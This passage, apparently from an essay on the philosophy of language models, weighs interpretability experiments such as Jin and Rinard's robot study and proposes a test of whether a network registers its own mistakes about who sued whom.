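Jin and Rinard present their robot experiment as evidence against the strongest version of the sceptic's view. The training text never showed the robot's intermediate positions, yet the model's activations came to track them. A model can therefore learn more from text than which tokens tend to follow which. But the grids were also made of tokens, so a sceptic can reply that the model learned how one kind of text constrains another. Whether that counts as learning meaning depends partly on how "meaning" is defined. A standard definition of a program's meaning is what it does to its input, but most people would expect the meaning of a sentence about a lawsuit to involve some connection to actual lawsuits.

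The second of Wu's marks is the easiest to test. When the model wrote the altered sum as "4=1+2+1", it used the new number as a number, and Dumas and colleagues' averaged concepts could be translated or defined, depending on the prompt. A sceptic could describe both as operations on statistical positions rather than on content, though if the operations always match what the content would require, it is hard to say what further experiment could distinguish the two descriptions.

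The possibility of error is harder to test. If a network responds weakly to "The doctor sued the lawyer" after the original sentence, it has made a mistake by the experimenter's standard. To find out whether anything in the network registers a mistake, the experimenter could continue the text with "So the lawyer had to hire a defence attorney", which fits only the second sentence. If the network had confused the two sentences, it should assign this continuation a low probability. The feature for who sued whom should then change, along with later predictions about who might have to pay damages. Such a correction wouldn't satisfy every philosopher, but we wouldn't expect it from a network that only matched familiar wording.
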